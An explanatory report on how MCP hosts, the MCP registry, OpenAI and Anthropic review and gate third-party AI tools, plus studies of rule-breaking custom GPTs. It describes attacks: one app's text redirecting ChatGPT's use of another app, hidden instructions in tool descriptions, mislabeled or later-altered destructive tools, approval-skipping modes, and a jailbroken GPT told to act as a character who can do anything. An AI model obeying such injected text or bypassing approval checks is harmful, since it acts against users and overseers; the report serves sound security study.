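*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, July 2026) examined the applications in which a user would see a confirmation, which neither of the earlier studies did. It covered 1,723 open-source hosts from GitHub. The researchers first read the code of 50 applications by hand to identify the kinds of control developers used, and a language model then classified the rest. In a further sample of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's labels matched the researchers'.

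Only 37.2% of the applications had a step that blocked a tool call until the user approved it. In the other 62.8%, the model's request was enough to run any tool that was switched on. ChatMCP, for example, shows a window that the user can't dismiss without allowing or canceling the call, while NextChat sends the call straight to the server and logs it.

Other controls were more common. About 77% of the applications let users choose in advance which servers or tools were active, and 91% kept logs. Choosing tools in advance lets a user switch off the notes service's delete tool entirely, but not approve one deletion and refuse the next. If the clause is read loosely enough to count this as being able to "deny" a tool call, about 80% of the applications gave users some way to deny calls. The remaining 20% had neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools. A log can help their users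 find out what went wrong, but only after the tool has run.

These figures don't measure violations, because Bradner's definition of SHOULD lets a developer leave out the approval step for a good reason, and whether the developer had one can't be determined from the code. About 10% of the applications were infrastructure that manages servers and doesn't deal with end users directly, and another 22% were tools for developers who build or test AI systems. An approval step may make less sense in some of these. Majeed and colleagues also didn't count sandboxing as a control, although many developers of autonomous agents prefer it as a safeguard.

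On the other hand, the 37.2% may overstate how often people approve calls in practice. The researchers looked for an approval step in the code without running the applications. One application they counted, 5ire, lets the user allow a tool permanently, after which it presumably stops asking. The study also covers only open-source software, so it can't show how often ChatGPT or Claude asks for confirmation. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that the recommendation, unchanged since 2024, has not made approval steps the norm among open-source hosts.

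### The official registry

The MCP project also runs a public registry of servers, which is still in preview and is backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the server directory PulseMCP. The maintainers could have used the registry to refuse servers that ignore the specification's security rules, but they have chosen a much narrower role for it.

The registry does require publishers to prove they control a GitHub account or internet domain before listing a server under it, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. A stranger therefore can't publish a server in the notes company's name, but this check doesn't show what the server does.

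The Model Context Protocol moderation policy says that the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They do not remove buggy servers or servers with security vulnerabilities, so a listing does not imply a security review. The policy advises anyone who uses the registry to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and warns that the registry may contain material that breaks these rules.

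The maintainers give practical reasons for this. The registry is a community project with little capacity for moderation, and they want to keep it open and leave stricter choices to others. It holds only descriptions of servers, so they rely on the package registries that distribute the code, such as npm and PyPI, to scan for security problems. They also expect marketplaces that copy the registry's data to add their own checks. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* shows how a marketplace can attach user ratings and scan results to a listing. Host applications are supposed to get their listings from these marketplaces, not directly from the registry.

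Remote servers are the weak point. The registry accepts servers that are available only over the internet, with no package to download. The integrator never uploads the code to npm or PyPI, so they can't scan it, and any security check falls to the marketplace or the host. A marketplace is free to copy the listing without checking the server. When the maintainers take down a server, they mark it as deleted but usually leave its description available, and each marketplace decides whether to remove its own listing.

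## What do today's ChatGPT and Claude directories require, and what do they check?

OpenAI and Anthropic both scan software before listing it, and both can reject a tool whose label doesn't match what it does. They check a tool's published definition much more closely than the code behind it, which usually runs on the integrator's own server. In 2023, OpenAI relied on integrators to get the user's approval. ChatGPT and Claude now show the confirmation prompts themselves, and users or administrators can turn many of them off. Both companies revise their rules often, and some of the wording changed substantially between June and December 2026.

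### Submitting a plugin to OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, as of November 2026, individuals and businesses must verify their identity before submitting a plugin, and OpenAI rejects plugins published under an unverified name. Integrators then upload a package with the plugin's description, any skills and the address of its MCP server. To show that they control the server, they place a code from OpenAI at a web address on the server's domain or its parent domain.

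OpenAI then scans the package and the server. It collects each tool's name, description, inputs and annotations from the server. Annotations are labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Some problems, such as a skill that fails its security scan, block the submission, but others do not. In November, OpenAI told integrators that they could leave some automated findings unresolved and send them to the review team.

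Plugins with a server also need material for reviewers, including a test account filled with sample data, the eight test cases and a video of the plugin performing them. A plugin that contains only skills needs no test cases or video. The integrator prepares all of this material, so a reviewer who follows it closely sees only what the integrator chose to show. Reviewers may well go further, but OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

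OpenAI's list of common reasons for rejection is the clearest evidence of what reviewers look at. The reasons include sign-in details that don't work, test cases that give the wrong result, and annotations that don't match a tool's behavior. OpenAI also rejects plugins that return kinds of personal data their privacy policies don't mention. It advises integrators to run realistic requests and list every user-related field returned, which suggests that reviewers examine real output as well as paperwork.

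OpenAI no longer requires a written justification for each annotation on each tool. In July 2026, it blocked any submission that was missing one. By October, it had told integrators that justifications were "no longer required". If the automated review flags an annotation, the integrator can appeal and explain it then. The November review requirements still describe what a good justification contains, presumably because OpenAI had not updated them.

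The change probably makes honest mistakes a little more likely. Writing a justification makes an integrator think about each label and gives a reviewer a specific claim to test. For a destructive tool, OpenAI asked what the tool could not undo and whether it had safeguards such as a confirmation step. But a dishonest integrator could always write a false justification, and an automated check may find more errors than a reviewer skimming hundreds of explanations. OpenAI has not published figures showing which method works better.

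### Changes after OpenAI's approval

OpenAI's daily scans treat each tool separately. If an integrator adds one tool, changes a second and removes a third, the removed tool disappears from ChatGPT at the next scan, even if OpenAI holds the other two changes. A check that doesn't finish counts as not passed, even if it has found nothing wrong.

These holds don't cover the code behind a tool. OpenAI says it keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", so integrators can fix bugs or change what a tool returns without a new review. The changes reach users before any scan. Most web services work this way, and integrators would object if every bug fix had to wait for approval.

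Two other rules make it harder to get around the scans. OpenAI's October guidelines forbid general-purpose tools that can run operations the integrator has not listed separately for review. An integrator who moves the server to a different hostname must submit a new plugin. OpenAI also reviews user reports and may investigate a plugin and its server in response.

### Anthropic's Community and Verified labels

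As of November 2026, Anthropic automatically scanned each submitted server for compliance with its policy and, by default, listed it as a connector with a "Community" label. An automated process could then select connectors "flagged as highly useful to Claude users" for a slower, closer review that led to the "Verified" label. Integrators couldn't apply for this review.

Usefulness therefore determines which connectors are reviewed more closely, and a little-used connector that can delete files might never be. This is a defensible use of a small review team, because a fault in a popular connector affects more people, but it leaves early users relying on the scan. Before users connect a Community connector, Claude warns them that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth. In October, Anthropic said that Claude could suggest any connector in the directory during a conversation if it seemed relevant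 to the user's task.

For Verified connectors, reviewers run a functional test of every tool. Anthropic's December 2026 checklist for integrators requires each tool to return a successful response to valid inputs. If the connector requires users to sign in, a reviewer emails the integrator for a test account. Because this request comes during Verified review, the earlier scan probably can't test tools that require an account. Community connectors must meet all the same requirements as Verified ones, but Anthropic checks them against fewer.

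OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about who controls a server. Anthropic's August 2026 directory policy requires integrators to verify that they own or control any domain their software connects to. But as of October, Anthropic did not ask them to prove this by placing a code on the domain, as OpenAI and the official MCP registry do. Anthropic's reviewers do check whose services a connector calls, which should expose some impostors.

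It is less clear what Anthropic checks after listing a connector. Its directory policy mentions "initial and ongoing reviews" but gives no schedule, and under its terms, as of June 2026, Anthropic is "not obligated to monitor" listed software. These statements are compatible, since Anthropic may recheck connectors regularly but not want developers to be able to hold it to that. Anthropic also warns users that a connector's developer can change the tools at any time, and it does not describe any practice like OpenAI's of holding a changed tool until it passes.

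### The changed meaning of "Verified"

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* page said that Anthropic had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". By November, the page said Anthropic had tested a Verified connector's tools "for quality and compatibility" and that the connector had met the directory policy at the time of review. It added that verification "isn't a security audit" or a guarantee of how the connector will perform. Anthropic's main directory page had already included the statement about security audits in October.

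Anthropic might already have been doing the same functional tests in June and later decided that the word "security" would lead users to expect too much. Either way, the November wording is more useful because it describes what reviewers do and includes a warning that tools can change afterward. Anyone who connected a Verified connector in June had reason to believe that Anthropic had checked its security, and may not have read the page again.

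In its August policy, Anthropic says it reviews submissions to make sure they meet its standards for "safety, security, and compatibility". A scan for hidden instructions could count as a security review, but it isn't an audit, in which specialists would look for weaknesses in the server and its code. A user who sees only a checkmark can't tell whether Anthropic has done a scan or an audit.

### When ChatGPT and Claude ask for approval

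OpenAI has not directly replaced its 2023 rule that plugins must ask the user first. In November 2026, it instead advised integrators to use "the host's confirmation prompts for destructive actions". Anthropic's directory policy does not require connectors to ask users for approval.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, as of September 2026, describes four settings:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from an app or changes anything.
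- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions without asking, and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT carries out any supported action without asking.

The low-risk setting applies unless a user, administrator or app-specific policy overrides it. OpenAI does not define "low-risk", but it gives examples of actions that may need extra review, such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something. A user who has never changed the settings will therefore probably see a prompt before a deletion. OpenAI stated in its June security whitepaper that ChatGPT requires confirmation before external write actions, but the September default is looser and presumably lets some small changes through without a prompt.

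People with personal accounts can turn off most approval prompts for an app. When ChatGPT asks for approval, it sometimes offers an "Always allow" button. Some apps and connected accounts also have an "Allow all actions" option, but the standard setting that covers every app does not. A saved approval doesn't cover actions that OpenAI thinks need an additional safety review.

In a company's workspace, members can't save an "Always allow" choice for these actions. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, as of September 2026, administrators choose the workspace's default level and can set a different one for each app, including "Allow all actions" where the app supports it. In July, OpenAI had called its most permissive option "Never ask", which described its effect more clearly. Employees can also build workspace agents to carry out tasks in ChatGPT,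 and the person who builds an agent decides when it asks its users for approval.

Administrators can also set limits that don't depend on anyone reading an approval prompt. OpenAI's whitepaper describes rules on a tool's inputs, such as allowing an email tool to send only to addresses at the company's domain. If injected text caused the model to email an outside address, the call would break the rule, whereas a busy employee might have approved it without checking the address.

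Claude's settings are similar. On Team and Enterprise plans, organization owners can set each tool, or a whole category of tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". As of early December 2026, Anthropic said that individual users could not override these choices. According to Anthropic's checklist for Claude more generally, read-only tools can run without a prompt and destructive tools "can require" one, depending on the settings of the user, the organization and the conversation. This is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's because Anthropic doesn't say that Claude will ask before every deletion, or even most of them.

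Whether Claude asks before using a tool may depend heavily on the conversation's mode. *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a third-party training course, describes three. In Manual mode, Claude asks before it uses a tool marked "Needs approval". In Auto mode, Claude checks each action for signs of data theft or prompt injection and decides for itself whether to proceed, though it won't automatically approve certain sensitive actions. In Skip mode, Claude uses "Needs approval" tools without asking. A blocked tool stays blocked in all three modes.

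If this is right, a user could avoid an owner's "Needs approval" setting by choosing Skip mode. That would seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement about overrides, unless owners can disable Skip mode. Auto mode lets a model decide whether to approve an action, and prompt injection could mislead that model. An organization that wants to be certain a tool won't run should block it.

Anthropic also keeps some permission prompts even after a user gives general approval. According to its *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, users of the browser extension, which lets Claude act on websites, can choose to always allow actions on a site. Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

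### Seven rules and the checks behind them

The table covers seven rules and the five levels of enforcement for each. A company's name means it describes that step for that rule in its published documents. Where only one company appears, the other has not stated that it takes the step.

| Rule | Stated | Attested | Checked at listing | Rechecked after listing | Enforced at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
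| A person approves risky actions | OpenAI, as advice | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Both, depending on settings |
| Annotations match what tools do | Both | Both | Both | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Descriptions match what tools do | Both | Both | Both | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Tools collect only the data they need | Both | Both | Both | OpenAI, for input fields | OpenAI, if an administrator limits inputs |
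| No hidden instructions | Both | Both | Both | OpenAI | Both, in part |
| The integrator controls the server's domain | Both | Both | OpenAI, with a code on the domain | Not stated | Not stated |
| No money transfers | Both, with exceptions | Both | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |

The "Attested" column varies little because integrators promise each company that they will follow its entire policy. Anthropic is missing from the "Rechecked" column because it doesn't say which rules its ongoing reviews cover.

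User approval is the only rule in the table that both companies back mainly at runtime. They can do this because every tool call passes through the host. For most of the other rules, the evidence of a violation is on the integrator's server, where neither company can routinely see it.

For example, OpenAI forbids plugins from requesting a full conversation history "just in case", and Anthropic forbids connectors from collecting extra conversation data, even for logging. Reviewers can look for input fields that request too much data. They can also compare the data a tool returns with the integrator's privacy policy, but an integrator could pass that comparison by disclosing that its plugin collects more than it needs. Once a user's data reaches the integrator's server, the platform cannot verify what happens to it.

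Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden or encoded text, or that tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. OpenAI has similar rules, and in July its automated checks blocked invisible formatting characters in a plugin's listing text. But scanning a tool's description can't check the results it will return later, which can also contain instructions. Both companies say they have protections against prompt injection while the model is running. The table says "in part" for hidden instructions because these protections reduce the risk, but neither company claims they eliminate it.

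The ban on money transfers has exceptions, so finding a trading plugin in either directory doesn't prove that review failed. OpenAI's October guidelines rule out plugins that transfer money or trade investments, yet OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that certain plugins may let users review and confirm asset trades. OpenAI has presumably given these plugins special approval. Anthropic's policy allows written exceptions to its ban.

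### A calendar tool with the wrong label

Suppose a calendar company offers a tool called `tidy_calendar` that deletes duplicate events. The company has labeled it read-only, perhaps because an earlier version only listed the duplicates. The label breaks both directories' rules on accurate annotations, and a user could lose an event that only looked like a duplicate.

The identity checks would not help, because this is a real company using its own domain. The promises it makes when it submits the tool would not help either, because its staff believe the label is right. In July, OpenAI would have required someone at the company to explain in writing why the tool counted as read-only, and that person might have noticed the mistake, but OpenAI no longer required this explanation by October.

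Whether the automated scans can catch the false read-only label depends on the tool's description. If the description mentions deleting events, it contradicts the label, and either company's scan could flag the mismatch. But if it says only that the tool "finds duplicate events", the description and the label are both wrong but consistent, so a scan that reads only the tool's definition would have nothing to flag.

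A person who ran the tool would be more likely to notice the problem. OpenAI's reviewers have a test account with sample data, but they would notice the problem only if a test case used this tool, the sample calendar contained duplicates, and someone looked at the calendar afterward. The company chooses the test cases and sample data, so these conditions may not all be met.

Anthropic would probably list the tool as part of a Community connector without anyone having run it. If Anthropic later selected the connector for Verified review, its reviewers would run every tool, which is more thorough than working through five examples. They might still miss the deletion, because the tool would return a successful response after deleting a duplicate. To catch it, they would have to compare the calendar before and after running the tool.

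The company could instead label the tool correctly at first and add the deletion feature after approval. It can make that change entirely on its own server without changing the tool's name, description or label, so OpenAI's daily scan would find the same definition as the day before. Anthropic's ongoing reviews might catch the change if they include running tools again, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they do.

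The last chance to stop the deletion comes when someone uses the tool. OpenAI says that annotations "inform client safeguards" but doesn't say how much weight ChatGPT gives them. If ChatGPT relies on the label, it would treat the deletion as a read and carry it out without asking, unless the user has chosen "Always ask". Users with that setting would see a prompt, but the prompt might describe a tool that finds duplicates, and most people would approve that.

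Claude has the same weakness, since Anthropic says that read-only tools can run without a prompt. If Claude sorts tools by their labels, which seems likely, an owner who blocks all of a connector's write and delete tools would also miss a mislabeled one. In ChatGPT, an administrator can choose to automatically enable only new read actions, which might include a mislabeled tool.

As with the notes service, read-only permission on the user's account would stop the deletion regardless of the tool's label. A request for permission to change events could also alert a reviewer if every tool in the plugin is labeled read-only. But if another tool in the plugin legitimately creates events, the request would look normal.

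### The "Confused ChatGPT" study

Reviewers face a harder problem when a user connects several apps, because an app that looks harmless alone can affect how the model uses another. Wang and colleagues studied this problem in ChatGPT apps in 2026. They collected information on all 888 apps in the public directory on 4 May, 32 of which were OpenAI's own older connectors. The directory gained 369 apps in March alone, more than in the previous three months combined.

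All the apps in a ChatGPT conversation share the same context, the text that the model works from. The researchers showed that one app could add text to this context that changed how the model later used a different app. In their demonstration, the user's hotel search was run for the wrong city. The method worked on all six ChatGPT models they tested, although one needed different wording. They used only unpublished apps that they had written themselves.

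Part of the difficulty is that honest apps use the same features. The researchers found that 75 of the 888 apps (8.4%) used a function that lets an app send a follow-up message to the model. For instance, a language-learning app used it after a vocabulary quiz to request a practice sentence. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could analyze only about three-quarters of the interface code they found. If OpenAI removed the function, those apps would break, and a malicious app could still influence the model through the results its tools return.

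The researchers considered OpenAI's review "porous" for several reasons. OpenAI had not published security review criteria comparable to Apple's or Google's. A malicious follow-up message uses the same code as a legitimate one, so a reviewer would have to judge what the text means. Many apps also assemble that text while running, often from content on their own servers, and apps can download new code after approval.

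This is a good argument, but the researchers didn't test it by submitting a malicious app, and they acknowledged that review provides some defense. They also couldn't see any protections on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's November documentation supports their central point, which confirms that integrators can change what their tools return without a new review. OpenAI's daily scans might catch a malicious tool description, but they would not catch harmful text that arrives only in a follow-up message.

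The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report, then ruled it outside the scope of its bug bounty program, which pays people who find security flaws. The program treated prompt injection as model behavior, not a platform weakness. The researchers had also found undocumented options that made the attack stronger and harder for users to notice. No outside app in their data used these options, but every connected app could still use them in May.

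Ruling the problem out of scope doesn't mean OpenAI thought it was harmless. Bug bounty programs exclude many real problems, often because the company can't fix them with a single repair. Still, OpenAI could probably have removed the undocumented options quickly, and the researchers said that doing so would not affect any documented feature.

For the wider problem, the researchers recommended that ChatGPT show users every message an app sends to the model and identify the app. OpenAI's June whitepaper instead describes short messages, called "whispers", that some apps send to the model without them appearing as visible turns in the conversation. They are meant to update the model on what the user has selected in an app's window. OpenAI says it treats whispers as untrusted, monitors them, and requires user confirmation before any consequential action that follows.

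The researchers also suggested asking users to confirm a call to one app whenever another app's text might have led the model to make it. OpenAI's existing confirmation prompts would cover some of these cases, such as a hotel booking. They would probably not have stopped the misdirected hotel search, because a search only reads data, and ChatGPT asks before reading only when a user or administrator has chosen "Always ask".

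## How often do custom chatbots in the GPT Store break OpenAI's rules?

Two studies of the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of custom chatbots, measured rule-breaking differently, so their very different results can both be right. One study asked chatbots for forbidden content, and 58.7% of those tested gave at least one response that broke a rule. The other counted chatbots that openly advertised a forbidden use, which made up about 0.27% of those collected.

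### Custom GPTs and the rules of January 2024

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose, such as recommending hikes or searching academic papers. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language and can upload reference files, turn on tools such as web search, and connect outside services through "actions". The underlying model stays the same. Users see the GPT's name, its description and often some example prompts from the builder, called conversation starters, but they don't see the instructions.

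The store opened in January 2024, as OpenAI was phasing out its 2023 plugins. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had already created over 3 million GPTs, though many were private.

OpenAI also rewrote its usage policies for the launch. According to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), builders could not ask users for sensitive identifiers, act on their behalf without authorization, misrepresent a GPT's purpose or target children under 13. OpenAI also banned profanity in GPTs' names, along with GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities". Penalties included warnings, limits on sharing and exclusion from the store.

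OpenAI promised a new review system with "both human and automated review" and let users report GPTs. Within two days of the GPT Store's launch, it contained chatbots called "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check*. Their names alone suggested that they broke OpenAI's rule against romantic companionship.

According to OpenAI's European transparency report for 2024, the company ran a specially trained version of its moderation software when a builder first made a GPT shareable, and again when the builder submitted it to the store. Other software looked for GPTs that impersonated known brands. OpenAI could block a GPT from being shared, keep it out of the store, or only keep it off the store's home page.

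The public version of the moderation software checks for categories of harm such as harassment, self-harm and violence. A polite, affectionate chatbot may not fall into any of them, which could explain how "Virtual Sweetheart" passed moderation. The report also describes human investigators and human checks on the software's accuracy, but it doesn't say how many GPTs a person reviewed before they appeared in the store.

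### Five requests to each of 782 GPTs

In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested GPTs by asking them to break OpenAI's rules. They chose three rules and searched the store for GPTs on related subjects. They could test 782 of the 821 GPTs they found.

| Category | Search terms | OpenAI's rule | GPTs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | girlfriend, boyfriend, romantic, relationship, sex | No GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" | 98.0% |
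| Academic | academic, homework, assignment, exam, research | No misuse of the platform for academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | hacker, hacking, cybersecurity, code, coding | No compromising the privacy of others | 7.4% |

OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each GPT based on its title and description. One asked how to create a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. The researchers' software typed the requests into the ChatGPT website, and GPT-4o judged each response against a more detailed version of the rule. The researchers counted a GPT as non-compliant if it gave even one violating response, and 459 of the 782 GPTs did.

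To check the judge, a researcher labeled 40 requests and responses by hand. The judge's labels matched the researcher's on 39 of the 40, an accuracy of 97.5%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of real violations it flagged, was 0.975.

That is a small sample, and errors add up over each GPT's five responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of compliant responses, it would wrongly flag about 12% of compliant GPTs. Its real error rate was probably lower, at least for cybersecurity, where it flagged only 7.4% of all GPTs.

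The researchers had also prepared deceptive requests, which used role-play or stories to ask for forbidden content indirectly. Three of them independently judged a sample of responses and agreed little more often than chance would predict, so the team left these requests out of the large test. The three judges agreed much better on direct requests.

A larger doubt is whether the researchers' detailed rules match OpenAI's. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, but the researchers' version forbids any romantic role-play. A relationship-advice GPT that once agrees to play someone's partner would break their version, even though it isn't really dedicated to romantic companionship. In the academic category, a popular GPT advertised for searching and summarizing documents wrote a complete university essay on request. Whether this counts as academic dishonesty depends partly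 on what the user does with the essay.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has the final say on how to interpret its rules. They also call their rates a lower bound, because longer conversations or more cunning questioning might expose more violations. That is reasonable for violations of their own criteria, but where those criteria are stricter than OpenAI's rules, the rates could overstate how often chatbots break the rules.

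### The same requests to ordinary ChatGPT

A GPT might break a rule because of its builder's instructions or because the underlying model would have answered the same way. To find out which, the researchers sent the same requests to ChatGPT without customization, which they managed for 688 of the 782 sets.

The custom GPTs gave at least one violating response to 382 of these sets (56%). Ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4 did so for 362 (53%), and the results for GPT-4o were almost identical. In 348 cases, both the custom GPT and GPT-4 broke the rule.

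Of the 94 missing sets, 77 belonged to GPTs that had broken a rule, so the missing sets were not typical. But even if GPT-4 had answered all 77 acceptably, it would still have reproduced the failures of 348 of the 459 non-compliant GPTs, or 76%.

In the essay case, removing the GPT would achieve little if a student could get the same essay from ordinary ChatGPT. Reviewing listings more carefully wouldn't help either, because this one describes a harmless document tool. OpenAI would have to train the model to refuse such requests, block the responses as the model produces them, or write a narrower rule. The builder could instruct the GPT to refuse, but few people who make a document summarizer would think of it. Even so, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make builders solely responsible, as between them and OpenAI, for output based on their GPT's content and configuration.

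The builder of "Virtual Sweetheart" chose its forbidden purpose. OpenAI can fix this by rejecting or removing the GPT, without changing the model for everyone else. OpenAI also has better evidence than outside researchers because it has the builder's instructions.

The comparison with ordinary ChatGPT can't fully separate these two failures. If GPT-4 also plays a romantic partner when asked, a girlfriend GPT's violation looks inherited, even though its builder designed it only for that purpose. Several romantic GPTs went further than the base models by adopting explicit romantic personas or linking to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, which suggests their builders did this deliberately.

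### GPTracker's search for openly misused GPTs

In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues looked for GPTs with forbidden purposes across as much of the store as they could reach. Every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024, their software searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words, and it collected 755,297 GPTs in total. Because the search words were English, it may have missed a larger share of the GPTs in other languages.

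Researchers used a smaller version of GPT-4o to score how likely each GPT was to fall under each of 11 forbidden uses, such as fraud, malware and hate speech, based on the GPT's name, description and conversation starters. This flagged 3,166 GPTs. Two of the researchers then read the same listing text and kept only the GPTs that both considered misused, which left 2,051, or 0.27% of the total.

The largest groups were illegal activity (710 GPTs), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). The fraud group included many tools for disguising AI-written text from detectors. One builder made 97 such GPTs in four hours, the day after the store opened. But 92% of the builders involved had made only one misused GPT.

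The method misses builders who write innocent descriptions, so the researchers also checked the websites that builders linked to their profiles, using a service that combines the results of many security scanners. They found 50 malicious domains connected to 446 GPTs. One builder made 21 GPTs about subjects such as cryptocurrency and directed users to a harmless-looking site that forwarded them to a suspected phishing page. Another made 80 GPTs linked to a suspected malware site, and users interacted with GPTs connected to that site 139,435 times.

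Even if none of these 446 GPTs were among the 2,051, adding them would raise the share to only 0.33%. Both searches would still miss a builder with neither a revealing description nor a suspicious website.

### Why 58.7% and 0.27% do not conflict

Rodriguez and colleagues counted the document summarizer as breaking the rules because it wrote an essay when they asked for one, but Shen and colleagues would not have counted it, because nothing in its listing suggests a forbidden use. GPTs like this account for much of the difference between the two figures.

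The samples also differ. Rodriguez and colleagues searched for words such as "girlfriend" and "homework", which lead to the parts of the store where violations are most likely. Their 58.7% is an average over three categories, weighted by how many GPTs each search returned. A larger share of cybersecurity GPTs would have lowered it. Shen and colleagues collected GPTs on every subject, so their misused GPTs are a small part of a much larger total. They also had no separate category for romantic companionship, which had by far the most violations in the other study.

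A GPT can also advertise a forbidden use but fail to deliver it. Shen and colleagues sent the builders' own conversation starters to 1,314 of the misused GPTs. Without tools, the GPTs answered 77% of the prompts in the illegal activity group but only 46% in the hate speech group. The model's own safeguards presumably stopped many of the rest. One GPT that got past them explained how to cross borders illegally, which ordinary GPT-4o refused to do. Its hidden instructions told the model to act as a character who could do anything.

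An earlier study by Su and colleagues supports the lower figure as an estimate of open misuse. They reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and found that eight (0.8%) were misused. That is three times the GPTracker rate, but eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. Both results suggest that openly misused GPTs made up roughly 1% of the store or less.

Outsiders can't see how many forbidden GPTs OpenAI's review turned away, so this low share doesn't show that the review worked well. The 2,051 GPTs are more informative, because their builders described a forbidden use in text that OpenAI could read, and the GPTs got into the store anyway. Many stayed for months, and a few became popular. One of these, a tool for evading AI detectors, had about 300,000 interactions.

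The 58.7% figure is weaker evidence about listing review because it mostly reflects how the underlying model answers certain requests. The romantic category is the exception, since OpenAI could have found many of these GPTs by searching its own store for "girlfriend".

### What OpenAI did when researchers reported GPTs

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI examples of the violations they had found. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately, which the researchers considered unfeasible for so many GPTs. Two weeks after the exchange, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared, including ones for simulating romantic partners, cheating in coursework and malicious hacking. OpenAI therefore seems to have acted mainly against GPTs built for forbidden purposes, rather than those that inherited violations from its model.

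Shen and colleagues had much more success: they reported 1,804 GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 (73%) were gone by 25 September. Builders may have deleted a few themselves, but the report almost certainly caused most of the removals, since this was the largest wave of removals of misused GPTs in the researchers' data. Their evidence was probably easier to act on because a moderator could confirm most cases by reading the listing. To confirm the other team's cases, a moderator had to read conversations and decide whether the GPT or the model was at fault.

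Five builders made new misused GPTs after their old ones were removed. One of them lost "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" around 31 July 2024 and published "Vortex GPT" on 3 August. Checking builders' past violations might have caught this. OpenAI had an automated system that tracked each account's violations and could cut off repeat offenders, but it evidently didn't stop these five.

OpenAI's reporting form also performed poorly in a September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group used the form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT responses from the account of a fictional 13-year-old. Its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes one reply within two weeks. These reports concerned ordinary ChatGPT, not custom chatbots, and OpenAI may have acted on some without replying.

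Cost probably didn't stop OpenAI from testing GPTs itself. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 to write the requests and judge the responses for all 782 GPTs. At that rate, the same work for every GPT that GPTracker collected would cost about $10,000, plus the cost of running the GPTs. Outsiders can't test every GPT because ChatGPT limits how many messages an account can send. Shen and colleagues estimated that sending even one prompt to every GPT would take them four to six years.

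### Outside services and privacy policies

Actions are another problem because they can send parts of a user's conversation to a company that OpenAI doesn't control. About 2.6% of the ordinary GPTs in the GPTracker data had actions, compared with 4.4% of the misused ones. Shen and colleagues scanned the addresses of 90 services connected to misused GPTs and 500 connected to ordinary GPTs, and the scanners flagged none as malicious. But a legitimate company can collect more data than its users expect.

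As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* requires every public action, which connects a GPT to an outside service, to include a valid link to a privacy policy. This is OpenAI's main check on these services, but a working link doesn't make the policy accurate. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI "does not audit or control" how the services use or store data. ChatGPT may ask users to approve a request before it sends anything, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action.

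According to Rodriguez and colleagues' summary, Carrillo and colleagues found that many custom GPTs connect to third-party services that collect extensive personal data, and that the GPTs' privacy policies very often fail to disclose this properly. A builder can therefore meet the requirement to link to a privacy policy while leaving users misinformed. OpenAI's plugin reviewers now look for mismatches between the policy and the data collected.

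### The store in late 2026

OpenAI is now closing the store that these measurements describe. It plans to retire custom GPTs and help builders convert them into plugins. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, but some business and government workspaces will keep their GPTs until February 2027. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the change affects every ChatGPT plan, though the timing may vary. People with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs.

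OpenAI has also replaced the models that the researchers tested. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o's last use in ChatGPT, in business customers' custom GPTs, was due to end after 3 April 2026. Most of the violations in the 782-GPT study came from the underlying model, so the same GPTs could break the rules considerably more or less often today. The GPTracker figure depends less on the model because it is based on what builders wrote in their listings.

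OpenAI's European transparency reporting for 2025 has more recent figures for the GPT catalogue, but they count the measures OpenAI took against content. These figures can't show what share of GPTs broke a rule, because they leave out every violation that OpenAI missed. One piece of content can also lead to several recorded actions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

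OpenAI has also changed its rules, moving to a single set of policies for all its products in October 2025. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibit academic dishonesty and violations of privacy, but they have no separate section for GPTs and no longer mention romantic companionship. A girlfriend GPT that broke the usage policies in 2024 might comply with them now, even if its builder has changed nothing.

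## What did security researchers find in ClawHub, an open marketplace for agent skills?

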